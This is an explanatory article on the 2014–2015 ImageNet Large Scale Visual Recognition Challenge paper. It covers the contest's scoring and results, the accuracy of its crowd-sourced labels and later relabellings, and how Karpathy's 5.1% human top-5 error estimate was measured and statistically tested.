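# The 2015 ImageNet Challenge Paper (Russakovsky et al.) and Its Human Error Estimate

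## The challenge, its scoring and its results from 2010 to 2014

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs, sorted by the noun categories of WordNet, an English dictionary that groups synonyms under one concept and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. From 2010 to 2017 its makers ran a yearly contest on a subset of it, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC, or "the challenge"). Teams from universities and companies trained image-recognition programs on the same photographs, ran them on new ones, and sent the answers to the organisers for scoring. The challenge took its format from PASCAL VOC, a contest that began in 2005, but had 1,000 classes (the categories used as labels) instead of 20. In 2010 it used 1,461,406 images, compared with 19,737 in that year's PASCAL VOC.

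*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng et al., 2014) is the organisers' account of the contest's first five years. Olga Russakovsky of Stanford University and Jia Deng of the University of Michigan shared first authorship. Their ten co-authors included Li Fei-Fei, who had launched ImageNet with Deng and others in 2009, and Andrej Karpathy. They posted the paper in September 2014, and the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published it on 11 April 2015. They aimed to explain how to build a labelled dataset of this size, record the advances that came from the contest, and assess the state of recognition in 2014. The assessment included a comparison with a trained person, whose error they estimated at 5.1%.

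The contest grew from one task to three. In classification, which ran every year, a program names the classes of object in a photograph. In single-object localization, added in 2011, it must also draw a box around one instance of each class it names. In detection, added in 2013, it must box every instance of every class on a shorter list of 200 mostly everyday classes. Classification and localization use the same images, with about 1.2 million for training, 50,000 for validation with published labels, and 100,000 for testing (150,000 in 2010). Online crowd workers, paid per small task, checked the labels. After 2010 the organisers kept the test labels secret so nobody could tune a program to them.

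### Scoring

Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much, so each image in the classification task has one label, even if it shows several things. The paper gives the example of a photograph labelled "strawberry" that also shows an apple. A program that outputs "apple" has correctly identified something in the picture, but it cannot determine from the image which fruit was labelled. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and accepted the answer if any of them matched the label.

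Write $C_i$ for the ground truth label of image $i$, that is, the stored label that scoring treats as correct, and $c_{i1}, \ldots, c_{i5}$ for the five guesses. Let $d_{ij}$ be 0 if guess $c_{ij}$ equals $C_i$ and 1 if it does not. Over $N$ test images,

$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d_{ij}.$$

The minimum is 0 if any guess matches, so the sum counts the images on which all five guesses missed. Top-1 error counts the images on which the program's most confident guess missed. The organisers also tried a hierarchical error, which gave a smaller penalty for mistaking one breed of dog for another than for mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

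The order was the same, but the numbers were very different. In ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, the contestant Andrew Howard reports 14.2% top-5 error and 34.7% top-1 error for one version of his entry on the validation set. Some of that gap comes from images with more than one object, like the strawberry and the apple. Some must also come from uncertainty about a single object, because a program that rates two terrier breeds about equally likely can list both without penalty.

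A program's box matches a stored box if the area they share is more than half of the total area the two cover together. Detection is scored by mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) over rising levels of recall (the share of real objects found) for each class, then averages the results over the 200 classes. Higher is better for mAP, and lower is better for the two error rates. The detection prize officially went to the team that came first on the most classes. Russakovsky and colleagues report mAP instead because, they say, the two rankings always agreed. This is true of the winners, but not quite of the teams in fourth and fifth place in 2014.

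### The winners and the turn of 2012

| Year | Classification (top-5 error) | Localization (error) | Detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, 28.2% | no contest | no contest |
| 2011 | XRCE, 25.8% | UvA, 42.5% | no contest |
| 2012 | SuperVision, 16.4% | SuperVision, 34.2% | no contest |
| 2013 | Clarifai, 11.7% | OverFeat, 29.9% | UvA, 22.6% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, 6.7% | VGG, 25.3% | GoogLeNet, 43.9% (with outside data) |

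Classification error fell by more than three quarters between 2010 and 2014, and then to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The classes changed during the early years, however. In 2011 the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 classes, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", that nobody could sensibly draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues treat the years as comparable because the scale stayed the same. That is reasonable for a drop of this size, but a comparison from 2012 onwards is more reliable because the classes and test images then stayed the same. Error fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 6.7% in 2014.

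SuperVision made the largest single improvement, in 2012. The runner-up that year, the University of Tokyo's ISI team, had an error rate of 26.2%, nearly ten points higher, and the next three teams had 27.0%, 27.1% and 29.6%. ISI's error rate was no better than that of the 2011 winner, which suggests that hand-built methods had more or less stopped improving on this task by the time SuperVision won with a different method.

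Until then the leading teams had computed hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image, such as edge directions and colour statistics, pooled them into one long vector, and trained a fairly simple classifier on it. SuperVision (Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto) trained a deep convolutional network, a stack of layers of learned filters, directly on the raw pixels, so the network learned the features as well. According to the team's summary on ImageNet's 2012 results page, the network had 60 million parameters and took about a week to train on two graphics processors. A second entry, trained with additional ImageNet pictures, reached an error rate of 15.3%.

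In the organisers' class-by-class comparison on ImageNet's site, SuperVision beat ISI at classification on nearly every class. Its largest lead was 52 percentage points, for "weasel", while ISI's largest was 6. In localization, SuperVision did better than the University of Oxford's VGG team on 825 of the 1,000 classes, but it had no lead on the 239 classes whose objects are hardest to locate. It drew a correct box around the volleyball in about 1% of volleyball images, 65 percentage points below Oxford's older kind of detector.

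Other teams quickly switched to deep convolutional networks, which most entries used in 2013 and almost all used in 2014. The switch was a little slower in detection, where the University of Amsterdam's team (UvA) won in 2013 with hand-designed colour descriptors and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results.

### Data and method in detection

The best detection score rose from 22.6% mAP in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014, apparently the most sudden improvement in any of the tasks, but the two scores are not directly comparable. In 2014 the organisers added 60,658 fully annotated training images and opened a separate track for entries that used outside data. GoogLeNet scored 43.9% in that track, having first been trained on the classification images. The best 2014 entry that used only the provided detection data, from the National University of Singapore (NUS), scored 37.2%, according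 to ImageNet's results for that year, so the like-for-like rise was from 22.6% to 37.2%.

Russakovsky and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement in detection from 2013 to 2014 came from extra training images by looking for cases in which only one thing changed. The UvA team's 2013 system scored 22.6% when trained on the 2013 data and 26.3% when trained on the 2014 data, a gain of 3.7 points from data alone. The team's new 2014 method, trained on the same 2014 data, scored 32.0%, a further gain of 5.7 points from the change in method. Another system, R-CNN, gained 3.1 points from the larger detection set. Adding the classification images to the training data improved one system by 1.3 points and another by 3.4. Russakovsky and colleagues conclude that each addition of data is worth roughly one to four points, and that the 21.3-point rise between the two years' winners came mostly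 from better algorithms.

The conclusion holds up, though with less room than the headline numbers suggest. Within the UvA comparison, data accounts for about two fifths of the improvement. The 26.3% figure also has thinner support than the rest, since it comes from private correspondence with the UvA team and no contest entry stands behind it. And the fourth combination, the 2014 method on the 2013 data, is absent, so nobody can tell whether the new method gained more from additional images than the old one had. (The gains from classification data, 1.3 points for a 2013 system and 3.4 for a 2014 one, hint that it might have.)

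The Orange-BUPT team's detection entries in the 2014 contest also support the paper's conclusion. According to their short descriptions, the detectors differed only in the year of their training data. The one trained on 2013 data scored 26.6% and the two trained on 2014 data scored 27.1% and 27.7%, so the new images added about one percentage point at most. Perhaps the strongest evidence that method mattered is that NUS scored about eleven points higher than UvA's 2013 system could with the same provided data.

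### How much of a difference is chance

Every score would have been slightly different with a different sample of test photographs. Russakovsky et al. used the bootstrap to measure this variation. They drew $N$ images at random with replacement from the $N$ test images, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and computed the entry's score on that sample. They repeated this at least 20,000 times and kept the middle 99.9% of the scores.

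GoogLeNet's classification error was 6.66%, with a 99.9% confidence interval from 6.40% to 6.92%. A rough calculation gives the same width. With 100,000 images, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.0666 \times 0.9334 / 100{,}000}$, or about 0.08 percentage points, and a 99.9% interval extends 3.29 standard errors, or 0.26 points, to each side. VGG came second with 7.32% and an interval from 7.05% to 7.60%, so the order of the top two is not due to chance in the selection of test images. Third and fourth place, at 8.06% and 8.11%, are effectively tied.

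Russakovsky and colleagues state that the winner differed significantly from the runner-up every year, even at the 99.9% level. But the printed intervals for detection on provided data in 2014 overlap slightly, with NUS at 36.29% to 38.80% and the runner-up, a team from Microsoft Research, at 34.36% to 36.70%. The difference may still be significant, since both teams worked on the same images, but showing this would require a test on the paired results.

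These intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling images. Every bootstrap round reuses the same stored labels, so a wrong label stays wrong in all of them. The rounds also reuse one set of answers from each program, although a network retrained from a different random start would give somewhat different answers. Resampling also cannot show how the programs would perform on photographs collected by other people or by another procedure. An interval half a point wide therefore describes only the precision of a measurement on this test set.

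### Easy and hard classes

Accuracy varies widely across the 1,000 classes, which an average doesn't show. To study this variation without relying on one team's program, Russakovsky et al. constructed what they call an "optimistic" model. For each class, they took the best result that any entry achieved between 2012 and 2014, including entries that used outside training data. On classification, this model's average accuracy is 94.6%, or 5.4% error, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.7% error.

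The word "optimistic" is the paper's own, and it is justified. The entry for each class is chosen using the test results themselves, and the test set has only 100 images per class. Suppose ten entries all have a true accuracy of 90% on some class. On 100 images, their scores would vary around 90 with a standard deviation of 3, and if their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score 94 or 95 by luck. Real entries fail on many of the same images, which reduces this upward bias but doesn't reverse it. The pool of entries was also large. *Where have we been?*, Fei-Fei and Deng's 2017 retrospective, counts 29, 81 and 123 entries for the three years across all tasks.

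A second problem would remain even with more test images. Nobody could run the composite on a new photograph, because picking the best entry for "hook" requires already knowing that the photograph shows a hook. An entry that guesses "hook" too often will do well on hooks and lose accuracy on other classes, but the composite can use that entry for hooks and other entries for the classes where it does worse.

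The model therefore overestimates what programs could do in 2014. It is more useful for finding weak spots, since a class that scores low even after this selection was hard for all the programs. In classification, 121 of the 1,000 classes reached 100%, including "red fox" and "stingray". The worst class scored 59.0%, and the hardest classes included "hook", "water bottle", "velvet" and "restaurant". Localization scores ranged more widely, down to 23.0% for "space bar". In detection, average precision ranged from 92.7% for "butterfly" down to 8.0%.

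The share of the image that an object fills explains less of the variation in accuracy than one might expect. Its correlation with accuracy was only 0.14 in classification and about 0.4 in the other two tasks. To remove this influence before comparing kinds of object, Russakovsky and colleagues discarded the classes with the largest objects from each group until the groups had the same average object size in the image. They then bootstrapped over classes, whereas the earlier intervals had resampled images.

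Natural objects scored 97.0% in classification and man-made ones 92.8%. The gap was wider in localization (88.5% against 75.5%) and in detection (50.9% against 38.7% mAP). Deformable things such as water snakes also scored higher than rigid things such as mugs, 95.7% against 93.2%, but mostly because many of them are animals and therefore natural objects. Among man-made objects alone, the rigid ones scored 92.3% and the deformable ones 91.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

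Accuracy was 90.5% for objects with no surface texture and 94.6% for lightly textured ones, and this difference also remained when the authors looked at natural and man-made objects separately. It is less clear why man-made objects are harder. Their lack of texture may be part of the reason. The one-label rule may also contribute, since a water bottle usually appears among other objects that could be named, while a fox tends to be the subject of the photograph.

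Accuracy varied with the real-world size of objects, as opposed to their size in the image. Classification accuracy was between 93.6% and 93.9% for small and medium-sized objects, 97.0% for large ones such as lions and schooners, and 96.4% for very large ones such as mosques and steel arch bridges. Localization accuracy was 82.4% for large objects but 73.4% for very large ones, the lowest of any size, so the programs could usually name a very large object but often failed to put a box around it. Russakovsky et al. infer that very large objects appear against distinctive backgrounds, and that a classifier can identify a boathouse, for example, from the water and the jetty without having learned much about the building. This explanation fits the results, though they did not test it by altering the backgrounds. Some of the localization errors may also come from how the boxes were drawn, since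 the edges of a toyshop are harder to agree on than those of a lion.

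## How crowd workers labelled the images and how accurate the labels are

The challenge's scores all measure agreement with stored labels and boxes, so they depend on how accurately people made those annotations. A few researchers could have labelled PASCAL VOC by hand, but this dataset was too large for that. The organisers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and designed a separate procedure for each of the three tasks.

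### Votes on a proposed label

For the classification task, the organisers started with a class and searched for pictures of it, sending its WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so they added words from parent concepts ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Each picture was a candidate only for the class whose search had found it. The training images came directly from ImageNet. For validation and testing, the organisers collected new pictures in the same way and divided them at random between the two sets.

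Workers saw a batch of candidate images with a definition of the class and a link to Wikipedia, and marked each image that contained the object. The organisers asked them to mark an image even if the object was partly hidden or surrounded by other things.

Several workers voted on each picture, and the number depended on the class. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example that "Burmese cat" might need five votes for a good consensus and "cat" far fewer. To set the number, they had at least 10 workers vote on each picture in a random sample of the class's candidates. They used these votes to build a table of the probability that a picture is good, given its votes. They then collected votes on each remaining candidate until that probability passed a fixed threshold.

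A hypothetical example shows why the number of votes needed differs. Suppose half the candidate images are good and workers make mistakes independently. If each worker is right 90% of the time, two "yes" votes raise the probability that an image is good to $0.9^2/(0.9^2+0.1^2)$, or nearly 99%. If each is right only 70% of the time, it takes five "yes" votes to reach about the same probability. This calculation fails if workers tend to make the same mistakes. If most workers mistake another brown cat for a Burmese, more votes will mostly repeat the error. Since the table also seems to be based on votes, it would then assign high confidence to the wrong label.

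### Drawing one box and checking it

For localization, the organisers needed a box around every instance of the labelled class in all 150,000 validation and test images. From 2012, they also needed these boxes in about 524,000 training images. Each box had to be the smallest that contained all visible parts of the object.

The challenge adopted the system for drawing boxes that Su, Deng and Fei-Fei described in *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection*. One worker draws a box around one object, a second checks that the box is tight, and a third checks whether every instance has a box. If one is missing, someone draws another box. Su, Deng and Fei-Fei argued that catching careless work by having several people draw the same box and comparing the results would be wasteful, because drawing a tight box takes much longer than answering a multiple-choice question.

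Drawing a box once and checking it twice takes less time than drawing it three times independently, as long as checking is faster than drawing. Redrawing rejected boxes uses up some of the time saved. The organisers also mixed in images with known answers to catch checkers who were not paying attention.

The organisers tested the box-drawing system on 200 images from each of ten ImageNet categories, including balloon, bed, bottle and people. In 97.9% of the images, every instance had a box, and the instances without one were small, blurred or in strong shadow. Of the boxes, 99.2% were visibly tight, and the rest all overlapped the correct box by at least half, the contest's standard for a match. The ten categories were mostly everyday ones, so these results are weak evidence of accuracy on categories such as "space bar" or "steel arch bridge". From 2012, the organisers also manually removed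 3.5% of the images from the localization task, including images of banana bunches in which nobody could reliably separate the instances.

### A hierarchy of questions for detection

Detection requires a yes or no for each of 200 classes on every validation and test image, since a program loses points for reporting objects that aren't there. The two sets had about 60,000 images, and the classification task had 150,000 with one label each. Asking about each class separately would have multiplied the work by

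$$\frac{60{,}000 \times 200}{150{,}000 \times 1} = \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{150{,}000} = 80,$$

before anyone drew a box.

The organisers reduced the work by writing a hierarchy of questions by hand. For every image, workers answered the broadest questions, such as whether it contained a musical instrument, food, a vehicle, or a living organism other than a person. A "no" ruled out every class below that question, so workers went on to the next level only after a "yes".

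For a photograph of a dog on a sofa, answering "no" to musical instruments settles 17 classes, "no" to food 21 and "no" to vehicles 12. "Yes" to furniture leads to seven more questions, including one about sofas. "Yes" to living organisms leads to questions about whether the animal flies, how many legs it has, whether it is a mammal, and whether it is cat-like, dog-like or hoofed, and then to "dog" and "fox". Workers must also rule out turtles, squirrels and others one at a time, so the 48 animal classes take about 27 questions. If the photograph showed no living organisms, a single "no" would settle all 48. Most of the saving in questions therefore comes from objects that are absent, and few images contain more than a dozen kinds of object.

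A mistaken "no" to a question near the top of the hierarchy does far more harm than a mistaken "yes", because it rules out every class below it, while a mistaken "yes" only adds a few unnecessary questions. Russakovsky et al. therefore preferred plain questions such as "is there a mammal in the image?" to arguable ones, such as whether there is an animal that can climb trees. Some classes come under two questions, as "microwave" does under electrical items and kitchen items, and a wrong "no" to either can be enough to miss them.

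Workers confused banjos with guitars, flutes with oboes and backpacks with purses, despite example pictures and written warnings. The organisers manually checked the roughly 3% of boxes that overlapped heavily with a box for a different class, and removed about a quarter of them. These confusions mattered less for classification and localization, because the organisers could drop a picture if workers could not agree that it showed a trumpet, for example. Dropping disputed pictures does not remove pictures that workers agree on but label wrongly.

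### The claim of 99.7% precision

Russakovsky and colleagues report a label precision of 99.7% for the classification images, meaning that checkers accepted that share of the stored labels as correct, based on two checks. To check ImageNet as a whole, an independent group verified the images of 80 categories, sampled at random from every depth of the mammal and vehicle branches of WordNet, and accepted 99.7% on average. To check the challenge data, the organisers looked through 1,500 test images and found 5 wrong labels, an error rate of 0.33% with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 0.8%.

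The 2015 paper responds to critics' complaints about wrong labels. Russakovsky et al. judged the dataset "encouragingly clean" overall and said that most of the remaining errors were in fine-grained classes, such as similar-looking species of birds. They accepted these errors because they had to rely on non-experts to label so many images on a reasonable budget.

The reply accepts that this kind of error occurs and disputes only how often. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) worked with ecologists to examine the 13,450 validation images in 269 wild-animal classes. They found that 12% of the labels were wrong, with more than 90% wrong in some classes. That is about 1,600 images, or 3.2% of the whole validation set. Even if every other label is correct, the error rate for the whole set is therefore about ten times the organisers' figure.

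### Confirming a label or choosing one

Workers' lack of expertise is only part of the problem. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, criticised the question itself, which asked workers to confirm or reject one proposed label without knowing what the other classes were. A worker shown a small terrier and the label "Norfolk terrier" has little reason to say no without knowing that the list has 24 terrier breeds. If the search engine returned the wrong breed, the workers' votes are unlikely to correct it.

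"From ImageNet to Image Classification" (Tsipras et al., 2020) re-examined the labels of 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. Each image had about 14 possible labels, drawn from its stored label and the guesses of ten recognition models. Crowd workers considered each label separately and judged whether the image contained that object, as in the original labelling. For nearly 40% of the images, they accepted another label at least as often as the stored one. Even when an image showed a single object, they often accepted several labels for it, sometimes as many as ten. When new workers saw the most popular labels together and had to choose one per object, they chose far fewer.

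The experiment shows that the vote was a weak filter, so the accuracy of a label depends heavily on the web search that produced it. The 40% is not an error rate, because these workers were also non-experts and the stored label may still be correct if the search returned a matching image.

The same study found objects from two or more classes in 2,156 of the 10,000 images. In 650 of these, most workers chose something other than the stored label as the main object. In some pictures labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet), for example, the military uniform is more prominent than the helmet. Most such cases don't count as mistakes under top-5 error, which only requires the stored label to be among a model's five guesses.

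### Two new sets of validation labels

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) extended the side-by-side approach to the whole validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. They used six models to propose labels and kept the stored label without review where all six agreed with it. That left 24,889 of the 50,000 images to review. Five raters checked each of these, judging up to eight proposed labels at a time, and a statistical method combined their answers by estimating how often each rater was wrong. For animals, the stored label counted as a sixth rater's answer because the search results behind it often drew on expert websites.

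The resulting label set, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels on 46,837 images. The team set aside the other 3,163 images, which ended up with no label. The original labels are right for 90.02% of the images that kept at least one label. About 29% of the re-annotated images show several objects, or an object for which ImageNet has two names, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Beyer and colleagues consider their labels no better than the originals for fine-grained classes, where they think progress may need experts. Their shortcut could also hide errors, because models trained on ImageNet's labels may all make the same mistake.

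A team at the Czech Technical University relabelled 625 classes from scratch for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), leaving out most fine-grained wildlife because it was too hard to annotate. They found that about 5% of the images showed nothing from the list of classes. In August 2026 they released labels for all 1,000 classes as ReImageNet. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes these labels.

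The team trained seven annotators, who labelled the 50,000 images in 97 groups of related classes. For each class, they studied the pictures before labelling any, wrote a working definition, and renamed the class if the pictures did not fit its name. They then drew a box around every object that stood out on first viewing and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. They had boxes and classes suggested by models to work from, and used iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs, to help identify species.

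| Classes found in the image | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One, the same as the stored label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several, including the stored label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One, different from the stored label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several, none of them the stored label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| None | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to 6,036 images, the "about 12%" of original labels that Volkov and colleagues call incorrect. That 12% includes the 3.8% of images with no valid class. Several labels are valid for 33.3% of images, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier audits. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their early instructions, which asked annotators to find every object. The team dropped that rule when it led to boxes around things a few dozen pixels wide.

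The team acknowledges several limits. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and all had a European background, which may matter for a class such as "abaya". Model suggestions may have influenced them, a mistaken class definition affects every image of that class, and people differ in which objects they notice. The new labels cover only the validation set. A second round of checking was still under way when the paper appeared, though the team expected only minor changes. There was reason to check again, because on a set of difficult images where OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with the annotators, they accepted its answer, wholly or in part, about half the time.

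### How 0.3% and 12% can both be reported

The two teams must have counted different things, because chance cannot explain the gap between their results. The organisers randomly divided one pool of images into the validation and test sets, so if 12% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 1,500 should contain about 180 wrong labels, but the organisers found 5.

There is direct evidence for some of these reasons. Tsipras and colleagues showed that people accept many more labels when they see them one at a time. Luccioni and Rolnick showed that checkers with expert help find many errors in the classes where the crowd was weakest. The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) applied one rule to both relabellings and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong under ReImageNet, leaving out images with an unsure annotation, and 15.7% under ReaL,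 counting images with no label as wrong. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. One can estimate from these figures that roughly 6% of the labels are wrong under both. This is perhaps the safest number, since it depends less on either team's rules, and it is still close to twenty times the organisers' 0.3%.

The organisers probably judged each test image with its stored label in view, much as the crowd had. The same count of 5 in 1,500 also appears in their analysis of images that a person or GoogLeNet got wrong, so they may have looked hardest at those. Either way, subtle errors could easily get through. One validation image labelled "horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which non-experts can hardly tell from a horned viper. Volkov's team confirmed this only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The 80-category check was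 also easier in one respect than checking the challenge's labels, because it included broad categories near the top of the hierarchy, while the challenge has 120 breeds of dog.

The 12% could be higher or lower depending on how the classes are defined. The pictures under "tiger cat" include tabby cats, oncillas and actual tigers, and many of them would be wrong under a strict reading of the name. Volkov and colleagues probably lowered their count of label errors by rewriting definitions to fit the pictures. But their rule about objects that stand out may have raised it, if the stored label refers to something tiny in the background.

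The 99.7% figure is therefore best understood as the share of labels that a non-specialist would have no reason to reject when shown the image and label together. It is poor evidence that a well-informed person would have chosen the same label from the full list.

### What the new labels do to the scores

Volkov and colleagues rescored ten models on the 48,114 images with at least one valid class, counting a single guess as right if it matched any of the new labels. Models trained directly on ImageNet's labels gained only 0.05 to 1.2 percentage points. Models trained to match pictures with text gained 2 to 3 points, and large language models that accept images gained 5 to 6, with GPT-5.4 rising from 72.5% to 77.6%. Some of the increase comes from the more generous rule, but the same rule applied to every model, and some rankings changed. For example, SigLIP2-g, an image-and-text model, moved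 ahead of EfficientNetV2, which had been trained on ImageNet labels.

A likely reason is that models trained on ImageNet had already learned how its images tend to be labelled. Beyer and colleagues give the example of the class "desktop computer", whose pictures usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A program that named one of the valid objects at random would match the stored label about 30% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71% of the time, so they must have learned which pictures tend to be labelled "desktop computer" in ImageNet.

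GoogLeNet's top-5 error in the contest, 6.7%, is lower than the share of labels that Volkov and colleagues consider wrong. If the test labels are about as accurate as the validation labels, GoogLeNet included a wrong stored label among its five guesses on at least 5% of the images, and the 2017 winner, with an error of 2.25%, did so on nearly 10%. Many of these lists would also include the correct label, as when both vipers are among the guesses. In other cases, the programs may have learned the mistake from the training images, which the organisers had labelled by the same procedure.

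## How the 5.1% human error rate was measured

GoogLeNet's 6.7% error in the 2014 contest was hard to judge because nobody had measured how well a person does at the same task. The crowd workers' votes could not be used to measure this, because they voted yes or no on single labels, while a contestant must choose from 1,000 classes. Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the paper and then a doctoral student in Li Fei-Fei's laboratory at Stanford, made the measurement in about a week, shortly before the paper appeared.

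### The labelling page and the two labellers

Karpathy wrote a web page that showed one test image beside a list of the 1,000 classes. The list gave each class's name and a row of 13 example pictures from the training set. It followed the ImageNet hierarchy, so related classes, such as the motor vehicles, were next to each other. The labeller scrolled through the list or searched it by text, then clicked on up to five classes, which counted like a program's five guesses.

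Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, explains why he did most of the labelling himself. He considered hiring crowd workers and then paying undergraduates before he held a labelling session for members of his laboratory. Some of them had worked on the challenge for years, but they kept overlooking classes. He then used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 classes, but people still had error rates of 13% to 15%. He finally decided that the most efficient way to get close to GoogLeNet's accuracy was to go through the long training himself.

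Karpathy practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 images drawn at random from the test set, using the full list of classes. The paper calls its two labellers only A1 and A2, but these numbers and the 5.1% error identify Karpathy as A1. He notes on his website that people sometimes jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet". A2, another member of the laboratory, practised on 100 images and labelled 258.

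The average pace was about one image a minute, so 1,500 images amount to about 25 hours of work. Some images took a moment, while telling apart similar breeds of dog, bird or monkey could take several minutes per image. Karpathy writes that he enjoyed only the first 200 or so images.

The 5.1% error rate comes from the most persistent member of a group of specialists, after the others had found the task too hard. Karpathy's public version of the labelling page credits the figure to "our best annotators", but only one person achieved that rate.

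### The results

Russakovsky and colleagues report how often each person and GoogLeNet were right on the same images.

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both the person and GoogLeNet right | 1,352 | 219 |
| Only the person right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet right | 46 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 7 |
| Total images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Person's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error | 6.8% | 5.8% |

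Of the 1,500 images A1 labeled, A1 missed 76 and GoogLeNet missed 102, including 30 that both missed. GoogLeNet's error rate on this sample was almost the same as on the full test set, so the sample was probably about as hard as the rest. On the images A2 labeled, A2 did clearly worse than GoogLeNet, missing 31 to its 15. Later comparisons almost always cite only A1's result.

A1 and A2 both labelled 204 of the same images, of which A1 missed 11 and A2 missed 24, so A2's higher error rate was not simply due to harder images. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute the difference to practice, and nearly half of A2's errors to not noticing that the right class was on the list. That is plausible, but the two people may also have differed in patience and in how much they already knew about dogs, and a comparison of two people cannot separate these causes.

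### Whether A1's lead could be chance

The paper tests A1's lead over GoogLeNet with a z-test for two proportions. The test asks how often a lead this large would arise by chance if both had the same true error rate. Together they made 178 errors in 3,000 answers, a pooled rate of 5.93%, so

$$z = \frac{0.0680 - 0.0507}{\sqrt{0.0593 \times 0.9407 \times \left(\frac{1}{1500} + \frac{1}{1500}\right)}} \approx 2.01.$$

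A value of 2.01 or more has a probability of 0.022, which is the one-sided p-value in the paper.

This test assumes the two sets of answers came from separate samples of images, but A1 and GoogLeNet labelled the same images and tended to fail on the same ones. They missed 30 of the same images, and would have shared only about 5 misses (1,500 × 0.0507 × 0.068) if their errors had been unrelated. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends comparing two classifiers tested on the same items with McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which they disagree.

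A1 and GoogLeNet disagreed on 118 images, with A1 right on 72 and GoogLeNet right on 46. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is then

$$z = \frac{72 - 46}{\sqrt{72 + 46}} \approx 2.39,$$

with a one-sided p-value of about 0.008. The paper does not include this calculation, which needs only the counts in its table. A more cautious version of the test subtracts 1 from the difference between the two counts. *BACH* (2018), an account of a contest in classifying images of breast tissue, uses that version to compare medical experts with programs. Here it gives about 0.011.

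These p-values are all one-sided, so they cover only leads in the person's favour. A two-sided test is arguably fairer, because Karpathy set out to learn how people compare with GoogLeNet and had not predicted a winner. It doubles the paper's value to about 0.044 and the paired value to about 0.017. A1's lead is significant at the usual 0.05 level whether the tests are one-sided or two-sided, and the paper's own test somewhat understates the evidence for it. The size of the lead is much less certain, with a 95% interval for the paired difference of roughly 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

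### How far the figure applies to other people

The paper gives no confidence interval for A1's error rate. A1 made 76 errors on 1,500 images, which gives a 95% interval of about 4.1% to 6.3% using Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions. This interval shows how much A1's score might have changed with a different random sample of test images. It does not account for differences between people, because all 1,500 answers came from one person.

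A2's 12.0% error rate is far outside the interval, and so are the rates of 13% to 15% in Karpathy's earlier trials. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people with no special training tried Karpathy's public page. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. They were not a random sample, and with no time limit, each worked for as long as they were willing to. Even so, the best of the five made about twice as many errors per image as A1.

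Testing A1 on more images would narrow the interval around A1's score, but would not make the score more representative of people in general. Estimating a typical trained person's error would require testing many people with the same amount of practice, and the uncertainty would then depend mainly on how many people took part.

Russakovsky and colleagues also tried to estimate how well two people could do together. On the 204 shared images, they counted an answer as right if either annotator, A1 or A2, was right. This left 5 errors, or 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. They inferred that human errors are not strongly correlated and that groups of people might do better than individuals.

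The calculation favors the two people because it allows them up to ten guesses per image between them, while GoogLeNet had five, and uses the stored label to choose whose answer to count. The paper's "optimistic" model of the programs has a similar flaw. Combining A1 with GoogLeNet in the same way would give an error of 2.0%, since only 30 of the 1,500 images were missed by both. A real pair would have to agree on one list of five classes, and might sometimes drop the right one.

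The two people's errors also partly overlapped. A2 missed 5 of the 11 images that A1 missed, but only 19 of the 193 that A1 got right. The organisers judged that two of the five images both people missed had wrong stored labels, so better labelling by the two people could not have fixed those errors. With only 204 images, the difference between 2.4% and 4.9% is five photographs.

### What the person and the program got wrong

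The organisers looked through A1's 76 errors and GoogLeNet's 102 on the larger sample and assigned causes to most of them.

| Cause or feature of the image | A1 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained classes | 28 (37%) | 7 (7%) |
| Not knowing that the class was on the list | 18 (24%) | – |
| Too few example pictures | 4 (5%) | – |
| Several listed classes in one image | 12 (16%) | 24 (24%) |
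| Small or thin object | none | 22 (21%) |
| Filtered photograph | 1 (not the cause) | 13 (13%) |
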